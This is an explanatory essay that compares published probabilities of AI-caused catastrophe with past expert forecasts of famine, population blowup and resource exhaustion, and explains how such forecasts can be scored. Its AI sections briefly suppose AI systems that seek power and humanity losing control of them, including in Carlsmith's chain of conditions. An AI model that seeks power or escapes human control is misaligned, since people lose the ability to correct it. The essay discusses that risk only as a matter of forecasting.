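# What past expert forecasts of catastrophe imply for estimates of AI risk

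## What are the AI risk estimates, and how can a catastrophe forecast be scored?

Since the 1960s, scientists and other specialists have forecast mass famine, the exhaustion of natural resources, nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes. Many of these forecasts gave dates that have since passed, so we can now compare them with what happened.

More recently, experts have made the same kind of forecast about artificial intelligence. Those who worry about it mostly fear that people will turn powerful AI systems into weapons or lose control of them. People in the field informally use "p(doom)" to mean a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future).

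The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems act in line with human goals, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

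Some critics treat such estimates as the latest in a long line of failed prophecies. Others hold that AI is a different kind of case, so old forecasts of famine have little bearing on it. Judging either view requires knowing what AI forecasters have claimed and what would make a forecast of catastrophe right or wrong.

### The estimates in late 2026

The most systematic figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for high accuracy in earlier, mostly short-range, forecasting tournaments. The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event as an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*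 (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the experts gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, about twice the AI figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median forecast of four leading language models, each of which searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short rationale. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four forecasts differed considerably. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The figures also change over time because the models make new forecasts every week. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) put the 2050 figure at under 5%, which may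 come from a later run.

An older exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), best shows how specialists and generalists differ. The institute ran it from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Participants could earn money by persuading one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

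Those experts were not a neutral sample. Only about 30 of them answered the AI questions as specialists in AI. Across all fields, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. Readers raised this point in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and one suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world were already unusually open to strange conclusions.

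Individuals have given less exact estimates. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on stage in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He didn't specify an event or a date. Hubinger's post, reproduced in Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), roughly specifies both, putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He considers the risk from today's models low.

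In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI within about a century. His definition of existential catastrophe includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, not only extinction. A further difficulty, raised in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, is that Ord does not seem to state precisely what "unaligned" covers.

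| Forecaster | Event | Probability and deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.3% by 2030; 2% by 2050; 5% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AIRO models, September 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030; 6% by 2050; 12.3% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
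| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.35% by 2030; 5% by 2050; 12% by 2100 | Hadshar |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.01% by 2030; 0.73% by 2050; 2.13% by 2100 | Hadshar |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.02% by 2030; 1.1% by 2050; 3% by 2100 | Hadshar |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.0001% by 2030; 0.03% by 2050; 0.38% by 2100 | Hadshar |
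| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within a decade | Maxwell |
| Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | 10% by 2120 | Hadshar |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25%, no deadline | Axios |

Some individual estimates are more extreme. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, says 10% to 20% and adds that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

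### How much of the spread comes from definitions and dates

Much of the variation in AI risk estimates comes from differences in the event and deadline being forecast. The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.02% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 and a 12% chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2100, a 600-fold difference within the same group. For the superforecasters, the difference was more than 20,000-fold. Estimates vary much less between groups forecasting the same event by the same date. For an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity by 2100, the medians are 2.13% (XPT superforecasters), 5% (LEAP experts), 12% (XPT experts) and 12.3% (AIRO models). The highest is less than six times the lowest, even though the exercises were four years apart and one set of forecasts came from software.

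Estimates with different deadlines are most misleading when they share the same round number. If risk stayed constant from year to year, which is a crude assumption, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, and a 10% chance over a hundred years about 0.1% a year. Hubinger and Ord both said something like one in ten, but Hubinger's implied annual risk is ten times Ord's, and for a narrower event. The LEAP experts' 5% by 2100 would be about 0.07% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is constant, and the AIRO medians imply about 0.1% a year up to 2030, nearly 0.3% a year from then to 2050, and about half that for the rest of the century.

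Amodei's 25% can't be converted to an annual risk because, as *Axios* reported it, his answer gave no period. Spread over ten years, it would mean nearly 3% a year, and over 75 years about 0.4%. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, it cited the *Axios* report as an estimate of human extinction "within the next few decades", though his reported answer did not mention extinction either. Maxwell's article also altered Hubinger's estimate. Its headline drops the "more than", and the summary beneath it adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's post does not contain.

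The threshold of harm matters at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The same panel gave a 2% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by that date. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about the smaller event, giving it a 70% chance.

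The word "catastrophic" can hide this difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 AI experts from late 2025, respondents judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. LEAP's 0.3% for the same year is the chance of 800 million people dying, while this study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A financial loss of that size is far more common than the death of 800 million people. The experts also assumed business as usual, with no special effort to reduce the risks.

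The format of the question can also change the answer. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still matter.

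Some of the disagreement remains after all these corrections. Hubinger gives extinction by 2036 at least five times the probability that the median LEAP expert gives to a much milder event by 2050, a gap that differences in definition cannot explain. The XPT's experts and superforecasters answered identical questions after months of shared discussion, and they still differed eightfold on extinction by 2100. They differed even more at nearer dates, by about 37-fold for 2050 and 200-fold for 2030.

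### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

Checking a forecast requires a defined event, a date and a probability. Harford traces this discipline to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed early in his work on expert prediction that many pundits speak too vaguely to be held to account. For example, nobody can check a claim that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis, however authoritative it sounds, because it defines neither "crisis" nor "soon". Tetlock therefore tied each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited for the outcome.

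A carefully worded question leaves less room to dispute whether a forecast event happened. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the question concerned initial release and Anthropic had already released both models.

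Many statements that people remember as predictions are too vague to score. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that month of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). This warning may be entirely justified and a good reason to act, but nobody in 2030 will be able to mark it right or wrong, because "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

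A scenario is a description of how events might unfold, with no claim about how likely they are, so it isn't an error if those events don't happen. LEAP uses a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

Once someone attaches a probability to what would follow in a scenario, the result is a conditional forecast. If progress is slow, the median LEAP expert gives an AI-related catastrophe 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. An overall forecast is a weighted average of such numbers:

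P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe if slow) × P(slow)

If the two scenarios are treated as the only possibilities, the experts' overall 2% by 2050 corresponds to a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. This is a simplification, and medians need not combine as a weighted average. Someone who accepted both conditional figures but thought rapid progress 80% likely would arrive at 4.2%. That person would agree with the experts about how dangerous advanced AI is and disagree only about how soon it will arrive.

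The XPT partly tests whether its two camps were in that position. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold. The two surveys defined extinction slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that timing explains only a modest part of the dispute.

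Some forecasters multiply the probabilities of a chain of conditions. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated the chance that by 2070 it becomes feasible to build a certain class of powerful, planning AI systems (65%), that people then have strong incentives to build them (80%), that safe versions prove much harder to make than dangerous but attractive ones (40%), and that some of the dangerous ones seek power and do something like a trillion dollars of damage (65%). Each figure assumes the steps before it, and the product is about 14%. The method is useful because a critic can say which step is wrong.

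A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition is met. In a statement that Axios quoted, Christiano also wrote that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if people build it "without more robust alignment". If nobody builds superintelligence, or if alignment research succeeds first, humanity's survival won't show whether he was right, and it would be a mistake to count his forecast as a false alarm. That mistake is easy to make with older forecasts because forecasters often didn't state their conditions.

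### Scoring a set of forecasts

Forecasters have standard measures for scoring unconditional forecasts with dates. In an invented example, three people each give probabilities for the same ten possible disasters in the coming year. Ana gives each disaster 10%. Ben gives two of them 40% each and the other eight 1% each. Cleo thinks people worry too much and gives each 0.1%. One disaster happens that year, and it is one of the two Ben put at 40%.

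Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Ana is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the ten events she put at 10% occurred. But she has no discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, so her forecasts would not help anyone decide where to send supplies. Ben discriminates well. His calibration looks reasonable, since one of the two events he put at 40% occurred and none of the eight he put at 1% did, but two cases are far too few to tell a true 40% from a true 60%. Cleo does not discriminate and, on this evidence, is not calibrated either.

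The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Ana scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 on the disaster that occurred and (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 on each of the other nine, for an average of 0.09. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Using natural logarithms, Ana scores 2.30 on the disaster that occurred, to which she gave 10%, and 0.105 on each of the other nine, which she gave a 90% chance of not happening. Her average is 0.325. Lower is better on both scores.

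| Forecaster | Brier score, one disaster | Log score, one disaster | Brier score, no disaster | Log score, no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (10% on all ten) | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Ben (40% on two, 1% on eight) | 0.052 | 0.151 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
| Cleo (0.1% on all ten) | 0.100 | 0.692 | under 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ben has the best score on both measures in the year with a disaster. Ana's and Cleo's Brier scores are nearly the same, because the squared gap can never exceed 1, however confident the forecaster was. The log score has no upper limit. Cleo's is more than double Ana's, and it would have doubled again if she had said 0.0001%. This difference matters for catastrophes because someone who thinks the chance of one is one in a thousand would prepare very differently from someone who thinks it is one in a million, and the Brier score barely distinguishes their forecasts.

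The last two columns give the scores for a year in which none of the ten disasters happened. Cleo now comes first on both measures, by a wide margin. When disasters are rare, a forecaster who dismisses every risk will usually score best over a short record, until one of the disasters happens.

Extinction forecasts are even harder to score. Harford remarks that setting a deadline and waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that everyone will die. Forecasting researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One is to ask about smaller harms from the same source, which do occur and might carry information about the large ones. AIRO includes forecasts of this kind, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages.

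The other way, which the XPT used for every question beyond 2030, is reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other participants would say, and earned more the closer they came. Those with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for the whole group. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together. Some evidence links skill at reciprocal scoring to accuracy on short-range questions, but no such evidence can exist yet for questions about 2100.

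### What a single non-event shows

Most of the record of catastrophe forecasting consists of things that did not happen, so it helps to know how much one of them should count. Suppose one forecaster gave an event probability p and another gave it q, and the deadline passes quietly. The forecaster who said p had given that quiet outcome a probability of 1 − p, and the forecaster who said q had given it 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, the evidence therefore favours q over p by the ratio

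(1 − q) / (1 − p)

With p at 30% and q at 3%, the ratio is 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. An observer who had trusted both forecasters equally should now lean towards the one who said 3%, at about 58 to 42. That is a small shift, given that the two differed tenfold. Had the event happened, the ratio would have been 30 to 3, or ten to one the other way. (The log score contains the same information: the gap between the two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of this ratio.)

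The ratios are even smaller for the AI estimates. If 2050 passes without an AI catastrophe, that will favour the LEAP experts' 2% over the AIRO models' 6% by 1.04 to 1. If humanity is still here in September 2036, that will favour a 1% estimate of extinction by then over a 10% estimate by 1.1 to 1. A few years without a catastrophe therefore won't settle which AI estimates are right.

Scoring several forecasts gives stronger evidence than scoring one. If one forecaster gives each of seven events a 30% chance, another gives each a 3% chance, and none of them happens, the combined evidence favors the second forecaster by nearly ten to one. But this holds only if the cases are independent. Seven predictions that all rest on one theory of population growth, for example, count as closer to one case than to seven.

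A missed forecast tells us much more when the forecaster was confident. If an event fails to happen, the evidence favors a forecaster who gave it 3% over one who gave it 90% by 9.7 to 1, and over one who gave it 99% by 97 to 1. A deadline that passes without a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against people who were nearly certain of one, but weak evidence against people who saw a serious risk and put it below 50%. Many older forecasters gave no number, so whoever scores them has to supply one. If "likely" meant 60%, the same comparison counts a miss against the forecaster by about 2.4 to 1; if it meant 95%, by about 19 to 1.

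## Did the forecasts of famine and overpopulation come true?

Forecasters in the late 1960s were nearly certain that famines would come by specific dates. No famine on the scale they predicted occurred in the 1970s or has occurred since. World population also did not become infinite on 13 November 2026, the date that three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated in 1960, partly as a joke. Over the same years, United Nations demographers projected world population in 2000 to within a few percent.

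### Two forecasts of mass starvation

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known forecast, in *The Population Bomb* (1968). He wrote on the first page that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to ...", and that no crash program could stop it. The book had been reprinted 20 times by 1971, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. The deadline seems to have been extended by ten years at some point, since the website Culture Change quotes the opening as "In the 1970s and 1980s".

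William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul had already predicted in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that "the calamity will be upon us by 1975" (quoted in Defant's *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, 2026). They thought no feasible measure could prevent it, so they proposed triage for food aid that would leave the countries they thought beyond saving, including India and Egypt, "to their fate". Ehrlich endorsed the idea, and in his most optimistic scenario the United States stops sending food to both countries. Ehrlich's book and theirs are close to a single forecast, since both relied on the same comparison between population growth in poor countries and the food those countries could grow or import.

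India was the main test. Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". He quoted Raymond Ewell, who could not see how the country would feed 200 million more people by 1980, and Louis Bean, an American economist known for predicting Truman's 1948 election victory. Bean thought India could produce at most 93 to 95 million tons of grain, and put the odds at two to one that production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two to three years. India harvested about 94 million tons in 1968–69, 99.5 million the next year, and 108 million the year after. By 1980 it had nearly 200 million more people and a grain harvest about a third larger, which fed the population at roughly the same poor standard as before.

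### How many people died in famines

Famines did occur in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, just before the Paddocks' deadline. The table gives rounded estimates that the development researcher Stephen Devereux compiled in *Famine in the Twentieth Century* (2000), with wider ranges where historians disagree.

| Period | Deadliest famines | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–61 | China | 15–45 million, often put at 30 million |
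| Rest of the 1960s | Biafra (Nigeria) | 1 million |
| 1970s | Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia | 3–4 million |
| 1980s | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique | 1–1.5 million |
| 1990s | North Korea, Somalia | 1–4 million |

If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, Ehrlich's forecast of famine deaths in the 1970s was about fifty times too high. It was also more than double the number of famine deaths in the whole twentieth century, which Devereux estimated at over 70 million.

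The worst famine on record, which killed 30 million people, had ended about seven years before Ehrlich's book appeared. During the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese government forced farmers into communes, requisitioned grain based on inflated harvest reports and kept exporting it. Few people abroad grasped how many people had died until demographers analyzed Chinese census data in the 1980s, so Ehrlich predicted an enormous famine without knowing how large the last one had been. He dated the "first dramatic blow" of the food crisis to 1965–66, when bad harvests cut food per person worldwide by 2%. Even the Chinese famine killed only about 1% of humanity, a tenth of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

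War or government policy was also behind the famines in Biafra, Cambodia and North Korea. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that democracies with a free press almost never suffer major famines. If he is right, a forecast based on farmland and birth rates omits much of what determines whether people starve.

Ehrlich's total looks less absurd if it includes people who died of disease after chronic hunger had weakened them. Around 16 million children under five died each year in the 1970s. Later research suggests that undernutrition contributes to nearly half of such deaths, which would mean some 70 million hunger-related child deaths over the decade. But hunger was already killing children on this scale when Ehrlich wrote. He cited an estimate that 3.5 million people would starve in 1968 and called that "a mere handful" compared with the numbers to come. He also wrote that nothing could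 prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". Instead, the rate fell from about 13 deaths per 1,000 people around 1970 to 10 by the late 1980s. According to an online encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, the undernourished share of humanity fell from 33% when the book was published to about 16% in 2010.

### Why the famines did not come

The immediate reason was higher crop yields. Plant breeders had developed short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without toppling over. With irrigation and fertilizer, these varieties produced what an American official, William Gaud, named the "green revolution" in March 1968, two months before Ehrlich's book came out. India's wheat harvest rose from about 11 million tons in 1967 to nearly 24 million in 1971. Worldwide, cereal yields rose from about 1.4 tons per hectare in 1961 to 3.1 in 2000.

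Grain production grew faster than population, rising 164% from its 1961 level while world population rose 112% (BDN Blogs, 2024). That implies about a quarter more grain per person. The figures probably end in about 2005, when population passed that level.

Ehrlich knew about the new seeds. He called them "hopeful signs" but thought it too early to evaluate their potential, which was reasonable in early 1968. Given that uncertainty, his claim elsewhere in the book that nothing could prevent the famines was unreasonable.

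Falling birth rates took effect more slowly and could do little to reduce the need for food in the 1970s, because most of the people who would need food in 1975 were already alive when Ehrlich wrote. Over the following decades, they slowed the rapid population growth on which the forecast was based. Women worldwide had an average of about five children in the 1960s and have fewer than 2.3 today. Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

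Rich countries had already gone through this change, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. As more children survive, schooling spreads and families move to cities, parents choose to have fewer children. Ehrlich described the process but warned that it would be foolish "in the extreme" to count on it elsewhere in Asia, in Africa or in Latin America. Fertility in Asia and Latin America has since dropped below the level needed to replace the population. In Africa it is still about four children per woman, so his caution has held up better there. DeGeurin (2026) notes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

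### The curve that reached infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them with one formula:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity.

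Ordinary exponential growth never does this. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles every 35 years, and it takes 35 years however large the population gets. The Illinois researchers assumed instead that the percentage itself rises with population, because people communicate, cooperate and so protect one another better from nature. In their fit, twice as many people grow at about twice the percentage rate:

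dN/dt = a × N^2.01

Each doubling then takes about half as long as the one before. With 100 years left, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, then 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Any exponent above 1 gives a finite end date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
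| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the doomsday equation's population forecasts were too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. The forecast caught up with actual population at about that time, but growth had fallen below the rate the equation requires much earlier. That rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or about 1.9% in 1975 and 2.1% in 1980. Actual growth was roughly 1.9% in 1975 and falling. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says the equation stayed on track only through 1973, which fits the growth rate but not the total. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the equation was doing well for twenty years after growth had stopped following it.

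The authors did not mean the date literally. Their subtitle makes it conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". Their margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the Friday the 13th was a joke. They also ran the formula backwards, which put a first human, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, well before the universe existed. They were serious that such growth had to stop and that people should stop it deliberately, by cutting the average family to "just a little above two children". The world average is now close to that.

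DeGeurin calls the estimate "dead wrong", and as a prediction of population in 2026 it was. But the condition in the paper's subtitle was not met, and the paper also contains a forecast that has held up well. Von Foerster and colleagues expected "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding humanity for at least three more generations. They wrote that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Although their date was the most outlandish in this literature, they were closer to the truth about food than Ehrlich and the Paddocks.

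The formula's close fit to past population was a poor guide to the future because it didn't show when people would start having fewer children. The formula matched two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of about 7%, and the authors calculated that Napoleon could have used it to find a doomsday date within 30 years of theirs.

### What the United Nations projected

UN demographers expected population growth to slow. They projected births and deaths separately for each region and age group, and their medium projections assumed that birth rates in poor countries would decline. For the year 2000, the projections from 1957, 1963 and 1968 gave 6.28, 6.13 and 6.49 billion people. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the largest error was 6% or 7%, over 32 years. The least accurate projection was the one from 1968, the year Ehrlich's book came out. It was too high, and it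 did not allow for hundreds of millions of extra deaths.

The UN's earlier record was worse. In 1951 it projected a world population of between 3.0 and 3.6 billion for 1980. The actual population that year was 4.4 billion, largely because death rates in poor countries fell much faster than the UN's demographers expected.

World totals also make the projection method look more accurate than it is, because errors for different countries partly cancel. A US National Research Council panel found in *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) that projections for single countries were off by about 5% on average after five years and 17% after thirty. In a 2001 study of UN projections since 1950, the demographer Nico Keilman traced part of the error to poor data on the starting population.

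Population is also easier to forecast than famine. It changes slowly, and a large part of the population of 2000 was already alive in 1968, while a famine can begin with one failed harvest or one government decree. The UN's success with population doesn't prove that its demographers could have forecast famines, but it does show that catastrophe wasn't the only reasonable forecast from the data of the 1960s.

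### Ehrlich's defense

Ehrlich later conceded some of this. Forty years after the book, he told Publishers Weekly (*PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*) that the green revolution had been "more successful than we expected". He and his wife Anne, who worked on the book, wrote in an essay quoted by the encyclopedia article that their scenarios "were way off, especially in their timing". They maintained that the scenarios had dealt with issues people in 1968 should have been thinking about. Defenders add that the warnings prompted action that reduced the danger.

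Ehrlich told readers that the book's three scenarios were "just possibilities, not predictions". In the mildest, perhaps half a billion people starve, and he challenged readers to invent a more optimistic one. But the disclaimer covers only the nine pages of scenarios. The forecast on the first page is unconditional, and in the chapter on food he wrote that "there will be famines".

Ehrlich had said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did, which undercuts the claim that action averted the disaster. The breeding work behind the green revolution also predated his warning, so the warning cannot have caused it.

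Ehrlich's most cautious passage comes at the end of the food chapter. There he compared the optimists' and pessimists' views, wrote that most of the evidence "seems to be" on the pessimists' side, and advised planning on that basis. His score depends on which passage we treat as the forecast. If the first page means 99% and the later passage 70%, he gave the actual outcome a 1% chance on the first page and 30% in the later passage, so the miss counts thirty times as heavily against him if we use the first page. The first page is the fairer choice because he opened the book with that claim and repeated its substance elsewhere.

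Some of Ehrlich's supporters no longer set deadlines. In Population Connection's *Letters to the Editor, September 2026* (2026), a reader who had met Ehrlich wrote that humanity had not averted the disaster, "only prolonged it with more technofixes". That might be true of other species or of the climate, but the reader gave no date or measure for the disaster.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and on 18 November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute to him as a scientist and public intellectual. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, an article in the magazine *The Argument*, Demsas (2026) objected that the tribute gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She is right about famine, and the quotation marks are hard to defend. But her title goes too far, because Ehrlich also warned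 in 1968 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was strengthening the greenhouse effect, although he could not tell whether the planet would warm or cool overall. His lost bet with the economist Julian Simon was about metal prices, which is a separate question. Demsas also credits him with being "remarkably specific", which is why it is possible to check his forecasts.

Her more serious charge concerns the harm a false alarm can do. Ehrlich closed the book with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that if he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts". This left out the harm that coercive population control could do. Demsas points out that he wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive sterilization campaign in India. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilized more than 8 million people,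 in some cases making ration cards conditional on the operation. India had run a birth control program since 1951, and the campaign took place under emergency rule, so it is hard to say how much Ehrlich contributed. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, holds that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth did influence oppressive policies.

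## Did the forecasts of resource exhaustion come true?

Most resource forecasts with a specific date have failed. Ehrlich bet that metals would get more expensive over a decade, but they got cheaper, and world oil production kept growing past several predicted peaks. The best-known work on the subject, *The Limits to Growth*, is harder to judge because in its main scenario the world economy grows until the early 21st century and population falls only after about 2030.

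### How the World3 model works

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented twelve runs of a computer model called World3, each covering the years 1900 to 2100. The Club of Rome, an international group of business leaders, scientists and officials, commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). World3 treats the world as a single region and tracks population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources.

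Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more capital produces more output to invest in capital. Other loops hold growth back, since hunger and pollution raise the death rate and depleted resources cost more to extract. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) puts extraction at 5% of industrial capital until about half the resources are gone, and 60% once only a quarter remain.

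In the "standard run", which continues the trends of 1900 to 1970, this diversion of capital causes the collapse. Too little capital is left to replace machines as they wear out, so industry shrinks. Farming then declines because it depends on industrial fertilizer and machinery, and the death rate rises. Population overshoots because of delays. For example, a baby takes about fifteen years to become a potential parent, so births remain high after output peaks.

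The MIT team assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. This sounds ample, but if use grows by a fraction g each year, a supply of S years lasts only

T = ln(1 + gS) / g

If consumption grows 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the current rate lasts 60, and one that would last 500 years lasts 76, so doubling the resources adds 16 years. World3 is more complicated than this calculation, but the same arithmetic explains why its run with doubled resources also ends in collapse. In that run, pollution stops growth.

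The runs with better technology fail for a similar reason. In one of them, pollution per unit of output drops to a quarter of its former level, but industrial output then quadruples, which takes 35 years at 4% growth. The result depends on the improvement happening only once. If pollution per unit kept falling by 4% a year, total pollution would hardly rise. A 2004 version of World3 includes a scenario with continuing improvements of about that size. Output eventually declines in that scenario because the technology is expensive, but it does not collapse.

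### What the book forecast

The MIT team wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and left the vertical scales off their graphs, but they also made a conditional forecast with a deadline of 2072. They wrote that, unless the world changed course, the growth of both population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, called collapse "within another few decades" the most likely result if nothing significant changed. If "few" means three, that period ended in 2022, but it could reasonably mean five, which would extend the period to 2042.

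*The Limits to Growth* did not predict exhaustion or collapse by 2000, though critics have often claimed it did. Turner shows that the economy is still growing in 2000 in every one of the book's scenarios. Some of these critics relied on a table of mineral reserves but ignored the column that assumed reserves were five times larger. If use kept growing, the table gave copper 21 years on known reserves and 48 years on the larger ones.

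Even the longer figure is little help in predicting when copper will run out, because reserves include only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit. The book listed 308 million tons of copper reserves. Mines have since produced about twice that amount, and known reserves are now nearly a billion tons.

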